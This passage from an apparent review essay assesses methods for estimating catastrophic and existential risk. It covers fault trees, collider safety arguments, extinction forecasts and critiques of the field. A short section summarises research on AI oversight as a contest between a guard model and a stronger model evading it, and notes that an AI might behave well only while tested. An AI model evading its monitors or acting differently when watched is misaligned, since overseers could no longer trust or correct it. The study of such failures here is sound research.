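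Dependent failures cause a related problem, because analysts can include a shared weakness only if they know about it. The Fukushima plant had many safeguards that were separate on paper, but in 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup power equipment of several reactors, and three cores melted. A global catastrophe could disable even more widely separated safeguards at the same time. For example, a severe pandemic might keep farm workers, power engineers and soldiers at home in the same month, although each of their institutions has its own emergency plan.

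Human intent is even harder to represent in a tree. Suppose a guard misses work one night in 100. Someone who comes by on a random night has a 1% chance of finding the building unguarded, but a thief who watches and waits will get in almost every time. Frequencies from ordinary accidents can therefore badly understate the danger from terrorists or hostile states. Willis and colleagues note that the risk of nuclear war can change rapidly because it depends on people's decisions, and they consider its true probability unknowable.

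### Applying it to artificial intelligence

Researchers have nonetheless tried to adapt the method to artificial intelligence. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, borrows techniques from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world and trace how each could lead to harm, instead of starting with known accidents. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands and record the evidence and assumptions behind them. Working through the system this way makes it harder to overlook a whole class of danger, and the record lets another assessor dispute a particular step. But the bands still depend on judgement, and the recorded assumptions may still be wrong.

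SaferAI, a French research organisation, applied a narrower version to cyberattacks later in 2025. Its researchers built nine models of attacks, divided each into steps and asked how AI might change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do. Human experts, and language models playing experts, estimated these quantities from AI systems' scores on tests of hacking skill. The researchers then combined the estimates by running many random simulations. Cybercrime suits this approach because it happens constantly and companies record their losses, which gives some of the inputs a factual basis, but there is no similar record of AI systems seizing control from people.

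In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark tried to measure the chance that such a safeguard would fail. They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker AI system acting as guard and a stronger one trying to get past it, and rated both with a version of the chess rating system. When the stronger system led by 400 points, a large gap, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game but only about 10% in a game of finding malicious code. The experiment accounts for intent better than an ordinary fault tree does, because the opponent is trying to win.

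These games are very different from safeguards in a real laboratory. Several AI monitors built from the same underlying model might all fail to catch the same trick, just as the two pumps lose power together, and multiplying their failure rates would then greatly understate the danger. An engineer can also estimate a pump's failure rate from inspections because being inspected doesn't change how the pump works, but a capable AI system might behave well only while being tested.

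## Particle colliders, a risk both traditions assessed

In a particle collider, physicists accelerate atomic nuclei or smaller particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. In 1999 some people began to worry that one of these machines might destroy the Earth. Physicists replied with calculations, and another physicist judged the results by the standards of risk analysis. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute later asked how the safety arguments might fail.

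### How a collider might destroy the Earth

Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei, when a letter in *Scientific American* raised the possibility of black holes. As *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts, the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure by replying that this was not credible, but he added that "strangelets", which became the main worry, were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but the press was soon asking whether RHIC was safe.

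Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contained many strange quarks, which are heavier. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one that came to rest would attract the positively charged nuclei around it, absorb them and grow. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that this could eventually turn the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

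Another fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

Creating a black hole seemed impossible at first, because gravity in RHIC's collisions would be about 10²² times too weak. But *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for dismissing the possibility. If space has extra dimensions, the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was building near Geneva, might produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed this radiation directly.

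### Experiments that nature has already run

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, many with more energy than any collider can produce. They have been striking planets, stars and one another for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a disaster, one should already have happened somewhere.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument against vacuum decay in 1983. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. If the chance of disaster in each collision were much above 1 in 10⁴⁷, the vacuum would probably have decayed already, so the chance that RHIC would cause it is at most about

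2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

This figure counts collisions between iron nuclei. Counting only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻²⁶, because such nuclei are much rarer in cosmic rays.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review all three dangers. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found strangelets harder to rule out by observation. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. But when a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the products keep moving at high speed, and a strangelet would probably break up before it stopped. The Moon's survival therefore gives no useful limit on the risk if strangelets emerge only from the very centre of a collision, an assumption Jaffe and colleagues thought bizarre. With more natural assumptions, their bounds on the risk ranged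 from 2 in 100 billion to no limit at all, depending on which collisions they counted as comparable to RHIC's.

Dar and colleagues avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. Any slow strangelets made in these collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, the chance of a disaster at RHIC over ten years had to be below 2 in 100 million. But this argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to come to rest near the collider, yet decay long before it could become part of a star.

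Jaffe and colleagues admitted that observation alone could not provide a fully satisfactory limit. They relied mainly on theory, which suggested that stable, negatively charged strangelets probably don't exist and that a hot collision is a very poor way to make them, and they repeated a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace. One deliberately generous model put the chance that RHIC would produce a typical dangerous strangelet at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

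CERN commissioned a safety report on the LHC in 2003 and an update five years later. By then RHIC had been running for several years, so Ellis, Giudice and colleagues could use its data in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) to check assumptions behind the Moon argument. They also calculated that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth had already been equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

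The difference in speed also matters for black holes, because a fast one might pass straight through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008) addressed this in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They argued that microscopic black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, most would carry an electric charge, so the ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, both of which have survived. If they somehow lost their charge too, white dwarfs and neutron stars would be dense enough to stop them. In any theory where a black hole could consume the Earth before the Sun died, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars long ago. Astronomers can see stars of both kinds that are at least a billion years old.

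Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but did not publish a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference held by the Future of Humanity Institute.

### How small is small enough?

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, complained that nobody had seriously asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. He multiplied the physicists' bounds on the probability of catastrophe by the six billion people then alive. The table applies this calculation to the main bounds for ten years of RHIC.

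| Evidence and assumption | Highest chance of disaster allowed | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon survives, and iron collisions at lower energies are a fair test | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars survive, and strangelets would destroy them quickly | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Stars survive, but strangelets might destroy them very slowly | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| The Moon survives, and iron collisions at RHIC's energy are a fair test | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
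| The Moon survives, but only gold at RHIC's energy is a fair test | No limit | Up to 6 billion |

The figures in the last column are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero. But he thought a bound could reassure people on its own only if they would still run the experiment when the risk was exactly that high. By the usual principles of risk analysis, a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as a certainty of killing 120 people. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people through, say, a radiation leak.

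The physicists had described their bounds much more favourably. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound allowed, however, RHIC would be expected to produce one dangerous strangelet in that time, which means a 63% chance of at least one. The Brookhaven committee said in the first version of its review that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the committee removed the phrase and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable.

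Such a level had almost no precedent. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, later suggested that Compton had made the figure up.

Kent therefore looked to existing safety policy. British rules for nuclear waste called for reducing risks to below one in a million a year, even for accidents that would kill only a few people. If that is the highest acceptable probability of killing five people, the equivalent limit for killing six billion is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations over the next billion years lowers the limit to about 10⁻²², though this figure, like Bostrom's arithmetic, depends on the hope of a very long future.

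One reply is that these thresholds ignore the benefits of research. Kent accepted this in part but thought the comparison with 120 certain deaths already allowed for the benefits. Others suggested accepting any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from asteroids, which Kent put at up to 1 in 100 million a year. He answered that an industry couldn't excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

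Kent's criticism is convincing against anyone who relied on the bounds alone. Jaffe and colleagues could reply that their theoretical arguments, which Kent deliberately left aside, implied a far smaller risk. But how reassuring those arguments are depends on how likely they are to be wrong.

### Survivors and the age of the Earth

The argument against vacuum decay relies on our own survival as evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom objected in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that this ignores an observation selection effect, because even if vacuum decay typically struck every 10,000 years, any observers would still find that they had escaped it so far.

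For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom could point to the survival of other planets and old stars, whose destruction we could have observed. Vacuum decay would arrive at the speed of light, without warning, so they looked at when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If each region of space were destroyed once in a billion years on average, a region would be only e⁻⁴, or about 2%, as likely to last 9 billion years as 5 billion. Nearly all observers should then live on planets that formed earlier than ours. Using a model of planet formation, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. They then assumed that nature is at least 1,000 times as likely as an accelerator to cause one, which puts the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

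In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent pointed out that the Earth's formation date is relevant only if a catastrophe could also have prevented the planet from forming. Vacuum decay could have done this, but an asteroid can only destroy a planet that has already formed. He also objected to the factor of 1,000, because the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review supported a factor of only 10. In a revised version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him for spotting loopholes and relied on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay, but they kept the figure of 10⁻¹².

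The philosophical objection had therefore led to a new use of astronomical data, although a physicist had to correct it. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) note that most estimates ignore this kind of bias. But if Thomas is right that long survival is evidence of low risk, the original argument didn't need the correction.

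### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, published in a journal two years later, raised a more general problem. A scientist who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

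where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The total is

(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

This is about 1,000 times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Reducing the reported figure to Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would hardly change the total. But when the reported risk is 10%, the same possibility of a mistake makes almost no difference.

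Scientists do make such mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The supernova argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. The error may also be in the physics. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium.

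For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a hypothetical limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed, has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. But they praised the layered argument about black holes, because each layer gives some protection if the one before it fails.

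The physicists supplied the possible mechanisms, the collision counts and the evidence from dense stars, which the formula could not provide. Their reports did not estimate the chance that their own reasoning was wrong, which Ord and colleagues explicitly included in the calculation. Neither group established what risk would be acceptable, though Kent came closest by borrowing a standard from radiation safety.

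The formula's weakness is that its last two terms are guesses. Retraction rates offer some guidance on how often arguments are flawed, but Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea how likely a disaster would be if the report's argument were flawed. In the example, raising that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 makes the total risk 1 in 10,000, while lowering it to 1 in a billion returns the total to the report's figure.

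The right guess also depends on the kind of mistake. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that finding a gap in the cosmic-ray bounds does not make strangelets any more likely. For example, an arithmetical error in the supernova argument would not weaken the theoretical case against strangelets. A mistake in the underlying physics would be more serious, because the theoretical arguments and the bounds share some assumptions and could fail together.

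*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, defends using rough and disputed probabilities when a decision can't wait. That is a fair reason to consider the last two terms, but it doesn't make them accurate.

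## Probabilities for events that have never happened

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had to guess how likely a disaster would be if a collider's safety argument failed. The field's best-known estimates of the total risk to humanity also rest largely on judgement. Four come from individual authors and one from an informal conference survey, reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). The five are often quoted together, although they cover different events and time periods.

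| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Human extinction | Next 500 years | 30% or more |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | No time limit | At least 25% |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation | By 2100 | At least 50% |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 19% (median) |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 1 in 6 |

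### Where the numbers came from

Leslie wrote that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was encouragingly high, "perhaps as high as 70 percent". If the risk is constant, this implies about a 7% chance of extinction per century. Leslie surveyed the threats but, as Beard and colleagues note, he also used the doomsday argument to help set his starting probability. Anyone who rejects that argument has a reason to adjust Leslie's figure.

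Bostrom's 25% has no time limit, so it is compatible with very little risk this century. In his 2002 paper he discussed individual hazards and indirect evidence, such as the absence of visible alien civilisations and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation. He then gave his "subjective opinion" that a figure below 25% would be misguided, but no calculation connecting that figure to the evidence.

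Rees gave even odds for the survival of "our present civilization", so a collapse would count as a failure to survive even if people later recovered. His book gives reasons for worry, including terrorism, laboratory accidents and environmental damage, but no method for turning them into a probability. Beard and colleagues classify the figure as one person's opinion, offered as a scientist's warning.

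They put a number from the economist Nicholas Stern in the same class. For his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, Stern assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which comes to 9.5% over a century. He needed the figure to decide how heavily to discount the welfare of future people, and did not derive it from a study of extinction.

In the 2008 survey, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The highest median estimates of extinction were 5% each for superintelligent AI and for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom. The median estimates were 4% for war of all kinds, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural pandemic.

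The survey also asked about smaller death tolls. The median chance of a natural pandemic that killed at least a billion people was 5%, a hundred times the median for extinction. For superintelligent AI both figures were 5%, as if an AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone. (These were medians for separate questions, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what any one respondent thought.)

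Sandberg and Bostrom said readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, and if some of these meant zero, the medians are too high. They also warned that people overestimate dangers that come to mind easily. They plotted each response as a dot but didn't say how many people took part. People who attend a conference on catastrophe may also be unusually worried about it.

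Later authors kept using the numbers anyway. In 2013 Bostrom cited the 19% alongside Stern's 9.5%, though he cautioned that the respondents might not represent experts more widely. In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong used the survey as their only source for the probability of unknown risks, although it had no separate question about them.

### Ord's 1 in 6

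Ord gave a separate figure for each hazard, so readers can see where his total comes from. He put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made risks. He gave other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology and permanent dystopia, a combined chance of 1 in 50, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 each. If these risks are independent, they combine to about 18%, or roughly 1 in 6.

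More than half of the total risk Ord estimates comes from AI. He has explained the AI figure as roughly an even chance that machines surpass human abilities this century, multiplied by a one-in-five chance that humanity then loses control of its future. His estimates allow for people responding to the dangers. If they carried on as before, he thought the total would be about 1 in 3.

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Varying only the AI figure within that range puts the total anywhere from about 12% to about 36%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum writer called MichaelA says even a factor of three seems too precise for such a subject. One commenter suggests that the factor comes from rounding. A number rounded to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale can be off by a factor of at most the square root of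 ten, or about 3.2. But the judgement behind the number could be off by much more than the rounding.

MichaelA points out that "unaligned" is ambiguous. It might cover only systems that pursue goals of their own, or also systems that obey a malicious owner, so two people could both answer 1 in 10 while estimating different risks. The figure for unforeseen risks is over 30 times the figure for nuclear war, and it is even harder to check because nobody can describe a scenario behind it.

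Other researchers disagree with particular estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, contrasts Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's view that extinction from an engineered disease is extremely unlikely. They may differ partly because Ord also counts a collapse from which humanity never recovers. But ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks robust probabilities are not possible here, so better definitions would not settle the rest of the disagreement.

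Breaking the total risk down by cause makes it easier to revise. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that nuclear risk had gone up and climate risk had gone down since he wrote *The Precipice*. He lowered climate risk partly because climate scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made extreme warming less probable without any change in the climate itself.

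The 1 in 6 figure is usually quoted without this detail. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) reports that the Australian politician Andrew Leigh had cited the figure in a speech. The article's headline calls the figure a chance of extinction, the same mistake Cremer and Kemp had noticed elsewhere.

### Reviews of the methods

In 2013 Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel complained in *Risk Analysis* that researchers and commissions called the risk of extinction high, yet based none of their estimates on a rigorous, suitable method. They compared seven methods for effort, transparency, credibility and other qualities. In one, the assessor divides the risk into separate threats and gives each a probability, much as Ord later did. In another, the assessor judges how strongly each piece of evidence supports survival or extinction. For example, the assessor might decide that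 human adaptability gives 30% support to our surviving the next thousand years and 10% to our dying out, leaving 60% uncommitted.

Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining methods and showing all the results to a panel of experts before asking for a final judgement. Beard and colleagues worried that this would blend different perspectives and lose what each had to offer. Their review covers 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Of its sources, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

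They rated ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups and usefulness for policy. The ratings are informal judgements.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
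| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting opinions by the person's reliability | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
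| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A Bayesian network is like a fault tree that also represents how failures depend on one another, and analysts can update it as evidence comes in. At the time of the review, nobody had used one to study existential risk directly. Prediction markets, where traders bet on events, have a problem with extinction because nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

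Researchers can still disagree when they have data and a formula. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that a laboratory working on dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic. They multiplied a 0.2% yearly chance that a worker would be infected by a 5% to 60% chance that the infection would spread worldwide, and got about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. The virologist Ron Fouchier used the same kind of model but argued that the historical data didn't reflect current safety standards, and his estimate was more than ten million times lower.

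A less obvious weakness of surveys is that medians don't combine the way one person's probabilities do. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 10%, 50% and 90%. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives 25%. But multiplying each expert's own two probabilities gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. A survey could report either 25% or 9% as the group's view.

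Beard and colleagues particularly recommend structured questioning of experts. In the Delphi technique, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. In a newer procedure, IDEA, they discuss their differences openly before submitting final estimates in private. Either would improve on a questionnaire handed out at a conference, though a group can still converge on a shared mistake.

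When David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, they disputed whether it could happen. He described other natural catastrophes, challenged them to explain why a disease could not be as deadly, and asked what such a disease would have to be like. All but one then accepted that it was possible, and they reached a reasonable degree of consensus. The discussion gave them good reasons to reconsider, but an interviewer who argues for a possibility may also push experts towards accepting it.

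Other recommendations would take very little effort. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, yet few people who publish estimates report having had any. Authors could also explain their reasoning and state their confidence in a probability separately from the probability itself, as the UN's climate panel does. Beard and colleagues think people avoid this mainly to protect their reputations, because admitting uncertainty makes an estimate look less credible.

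Baum replied that the ratings show a trade-off, since the methods that give better results are generally harder to use. The reviewers agreed but said the field could easily improve both its results and the ease of use of its methods.

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the reply, Baum also stresses that an existential catastrophe has to pass some threshold of severity. For any one hazard, its probability is therefore

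P = P₁ × P₂

where P₁ is the chance that the event happens and P₂ is the chance that it is then severe enough to count. Suppose a nuclear war has a 20% chance of happening. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that it would destroy civilisation and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would kill everyone, the risk is 2% by the first standard and 0.02% by the second. Historians and political scientists may be able to help with P₁, but P₂ depends on how the survivors would cope, which calls for different expertise. An expert who offers a single number for "the risk from nuclear war" has had to judge both.

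### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project asked more than 2,000 people to forecast world events and found that some, whom it called superforecasters, were consistently better than the rest. Their advantage shrank for events more than a year away. In the forum discussion *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, Carl Shulman, who had shared some of their forecasts, replied "Not by default" when a reader asked whether they also judged other existential risks.

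The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, asked them such questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and the institute published the results in 2023. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, mostly in AI, biological risks, nuclear war and climate change.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of either superforecasters or specialists, and later in mixed teams. Finally, each team read the forecasts and arguments of another team. Participants could update their estimates throughout, and the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Because nobody could collect a prize after human extinction, the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts.

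For the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
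| Extinction caused by an engineered disease | 0.01% | 1% |

The groups' estimates differed by a factor of about two for catastrophe, six for extinction, and a hundred for extinction from engineered diseases. They therefore disagreed less about whether a disaster would happen than about whether it would kill nearly everyone, which is the question on which the historical record provides the least evidence.

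Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The organisers said the most pressing question for future work was why each side's estimates had so little effect on the other. They later brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an eight-week project. The worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed at about 0.1%.

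This doesn't show which group was right. Many of the specialists had links with effective altruism, and people who think a danger is serious are more likely to choose a career studying it. Superforecasters have learned to give dramatic change a low probability, which is usually right over a year but might be wrong over a century. Estimates of low probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of rare events, their median estimate of extinction risk fell by several orders of magnitude.

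By 2025 the institute could check the tournament's short-term forecasts. Across 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6%.

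That is a reason to be cautious about the superforecasters' low figure for AI. But the estimate depends only partly on AI progress, and someone could be wrong about mathematics competitions yet right that capable machines would remain under control. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-run risk, so relying on the most accurate forecasters wouldn't settle the dispute.

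### Should anyone use these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident by induction from records of similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of species that built intelligent machines. Astronomers can deduce the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has a theory of that kind for AI. Without such records or a theory, the only reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's track record, and success in predicting elections or wars may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

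A track record is especially uninformative when the events are rare. Suppose two people forecast 100 independent disasters, and one gives each a probability of 0.1% while the other gives 1%. If none happens, the evidence favors the first forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, because there would be a 37% chance of no disasters even if the second forecaster were right. So a forecaster could overstate small risks tenfold for years before anyone noticed.

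Defenders of the estimates reply that people who refuse to give numbers still have to describe the risk in words, which hide disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility", then discovered that some of them meant 20% and others 80%. Readers can also challenge a stated number, and MichaelA could ask why Ord rated unforeseen risks so far above nuclear war only because Ord had published a figure for each.

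This is a good reason for researchers to exchange estimates, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that a guess gains authority when it is expressed as a percentage. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

Another reply is that every decision implies some probability, as Posner showed by working backwards from government budgets. Suppose a $1 billion measure would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. At the malaria-net price of $5,000 a life, saving the eight billion people now alive is worth $40 trillion, so the measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.025%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower, whether or not it states a figure.

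However, a decision shows only whether someone's probability is above or below a threshold. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3% both justify the $1 billion measure, so a government could adopt it without deciding between them. If the measure cost $50 billion, the threshold would be 1.25%, and the two groups would give opposite advice. Neither could cite a track record on extinction to show that the government should follow its advice.

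## The argument that the method is cut off from evidence

Disputes over single figures, such as the chance of extinction from AI, belong to a larger dispute about whether the founders' way of working keeps the field from the evidence it needs. The critics' general argument runs as follows:

1. The field's main conclusions depend on claims about the world, such as how likely a hazard is and whether survivors would recover.
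2. Definitions, imagined cases and arithmetic can't test those claims.
3. The field made too little use of the disciplines that can.
4. Its priorities therefore reflect its members' assumptions more than the evidence.

Critics reach this conclusion for different reasons, and some of them would reject each other's remedies.

### Cremer and Kemp's version

The fullest statement of this argument is *Democratising Risk*, which Cremer and Kemp posted online in December 2021 and republished in a 2024 anthology. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", the outlook on which Bostrom founded the field, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Together these views imply that an advanced civilisation could contain an enormous amount of value, that failing to build one would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent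 this.

Not every author in the field accepts every part of the approach, so Cremer and Kemp call it an "ideal type", a sociologist's term for a simplified model that real cases only partly match. They compare it with capitalism, which people can discuss in general although no two capitalist countries are alike. Some reviewers of their drafts still told them that the approach didn't exist or wasn't dominant.

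The ideal type fairly describes what the best-known books have in common. It is less useful for assessing the charge about evidence, because most risk estimates don't depend on it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit on the rate of natural extinction doesn't depend on any view about posthumans, and someone who cared only about people now alive could accept Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI. A critic who thinks a particular estimate lacks support has to examine the evidence and reasoning behind it.

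Ord puts the risk from AI a hundred times higher than the risk from climate change, yet he calls the case for it the most speculative of any major risk in his book. Cremer and Kemp think this ranking comes from asking how a hazard could kill everyone, which forces researchers to imagine the steps. Climate data limit what a researcher can plausibly imagine. When Cremer and Kemp wrote, far fewer data constrained stories about advanced AI, so an author could tell a more complete story that nobody could rule out. They warn that a field that looks for one hazard to kill everybody "will end up writing science fiction".

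Cremer and Kemp would ask instead how much a process adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world, and by which plausible pathways. They draw on climate science and disaster research as models for this approach. The UN's climate panel considers hazard, vulnerability and exposure, and also "response risk", the harm people do when they respond to a danger. Cremer and Kemp think the founders neglected response risk. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers they later kept, and the fear of extinction could justify almost anything, including the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discussed.

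They also accuse the founders of assuming that nobody can stop a powerful technology. Their counterexample is weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon. A 1976 treaty banned hostile uses, and research seems to have declined. This is a real precedent, though weather control offered armies much less than AI might.

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field's work into four subjects: the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different forms of society, the causes of global catastrophe and the causes of extinction. The two ethical subjects are mainly philosophical, but researchers can study the causes scientifically without first settling how valuable the future is. Cremer and Kemp also want citizens' assemblies to help decide which risks are worth taking. They think analytic moral philosophers dominate the highest levels of the field, so they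 want it to include researchers from more disciplines.

The most direct replies came on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Cremer and Kemp announced the paper. One commenter thought it took on too much at once and often asserted its case with a citation or two instead of arguing for it. They also complained that it ignored the arguments for speeding up protective technologies and never mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. Another replied that Cremer and Kemp had used the techno-utopian approach as an example of how values enter risk analysis, so they didn't have to refute it. That is a good defence of what they say about values, but their claim that the field ranks hazards badly still needs its own argument.

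### Critics with other grounds

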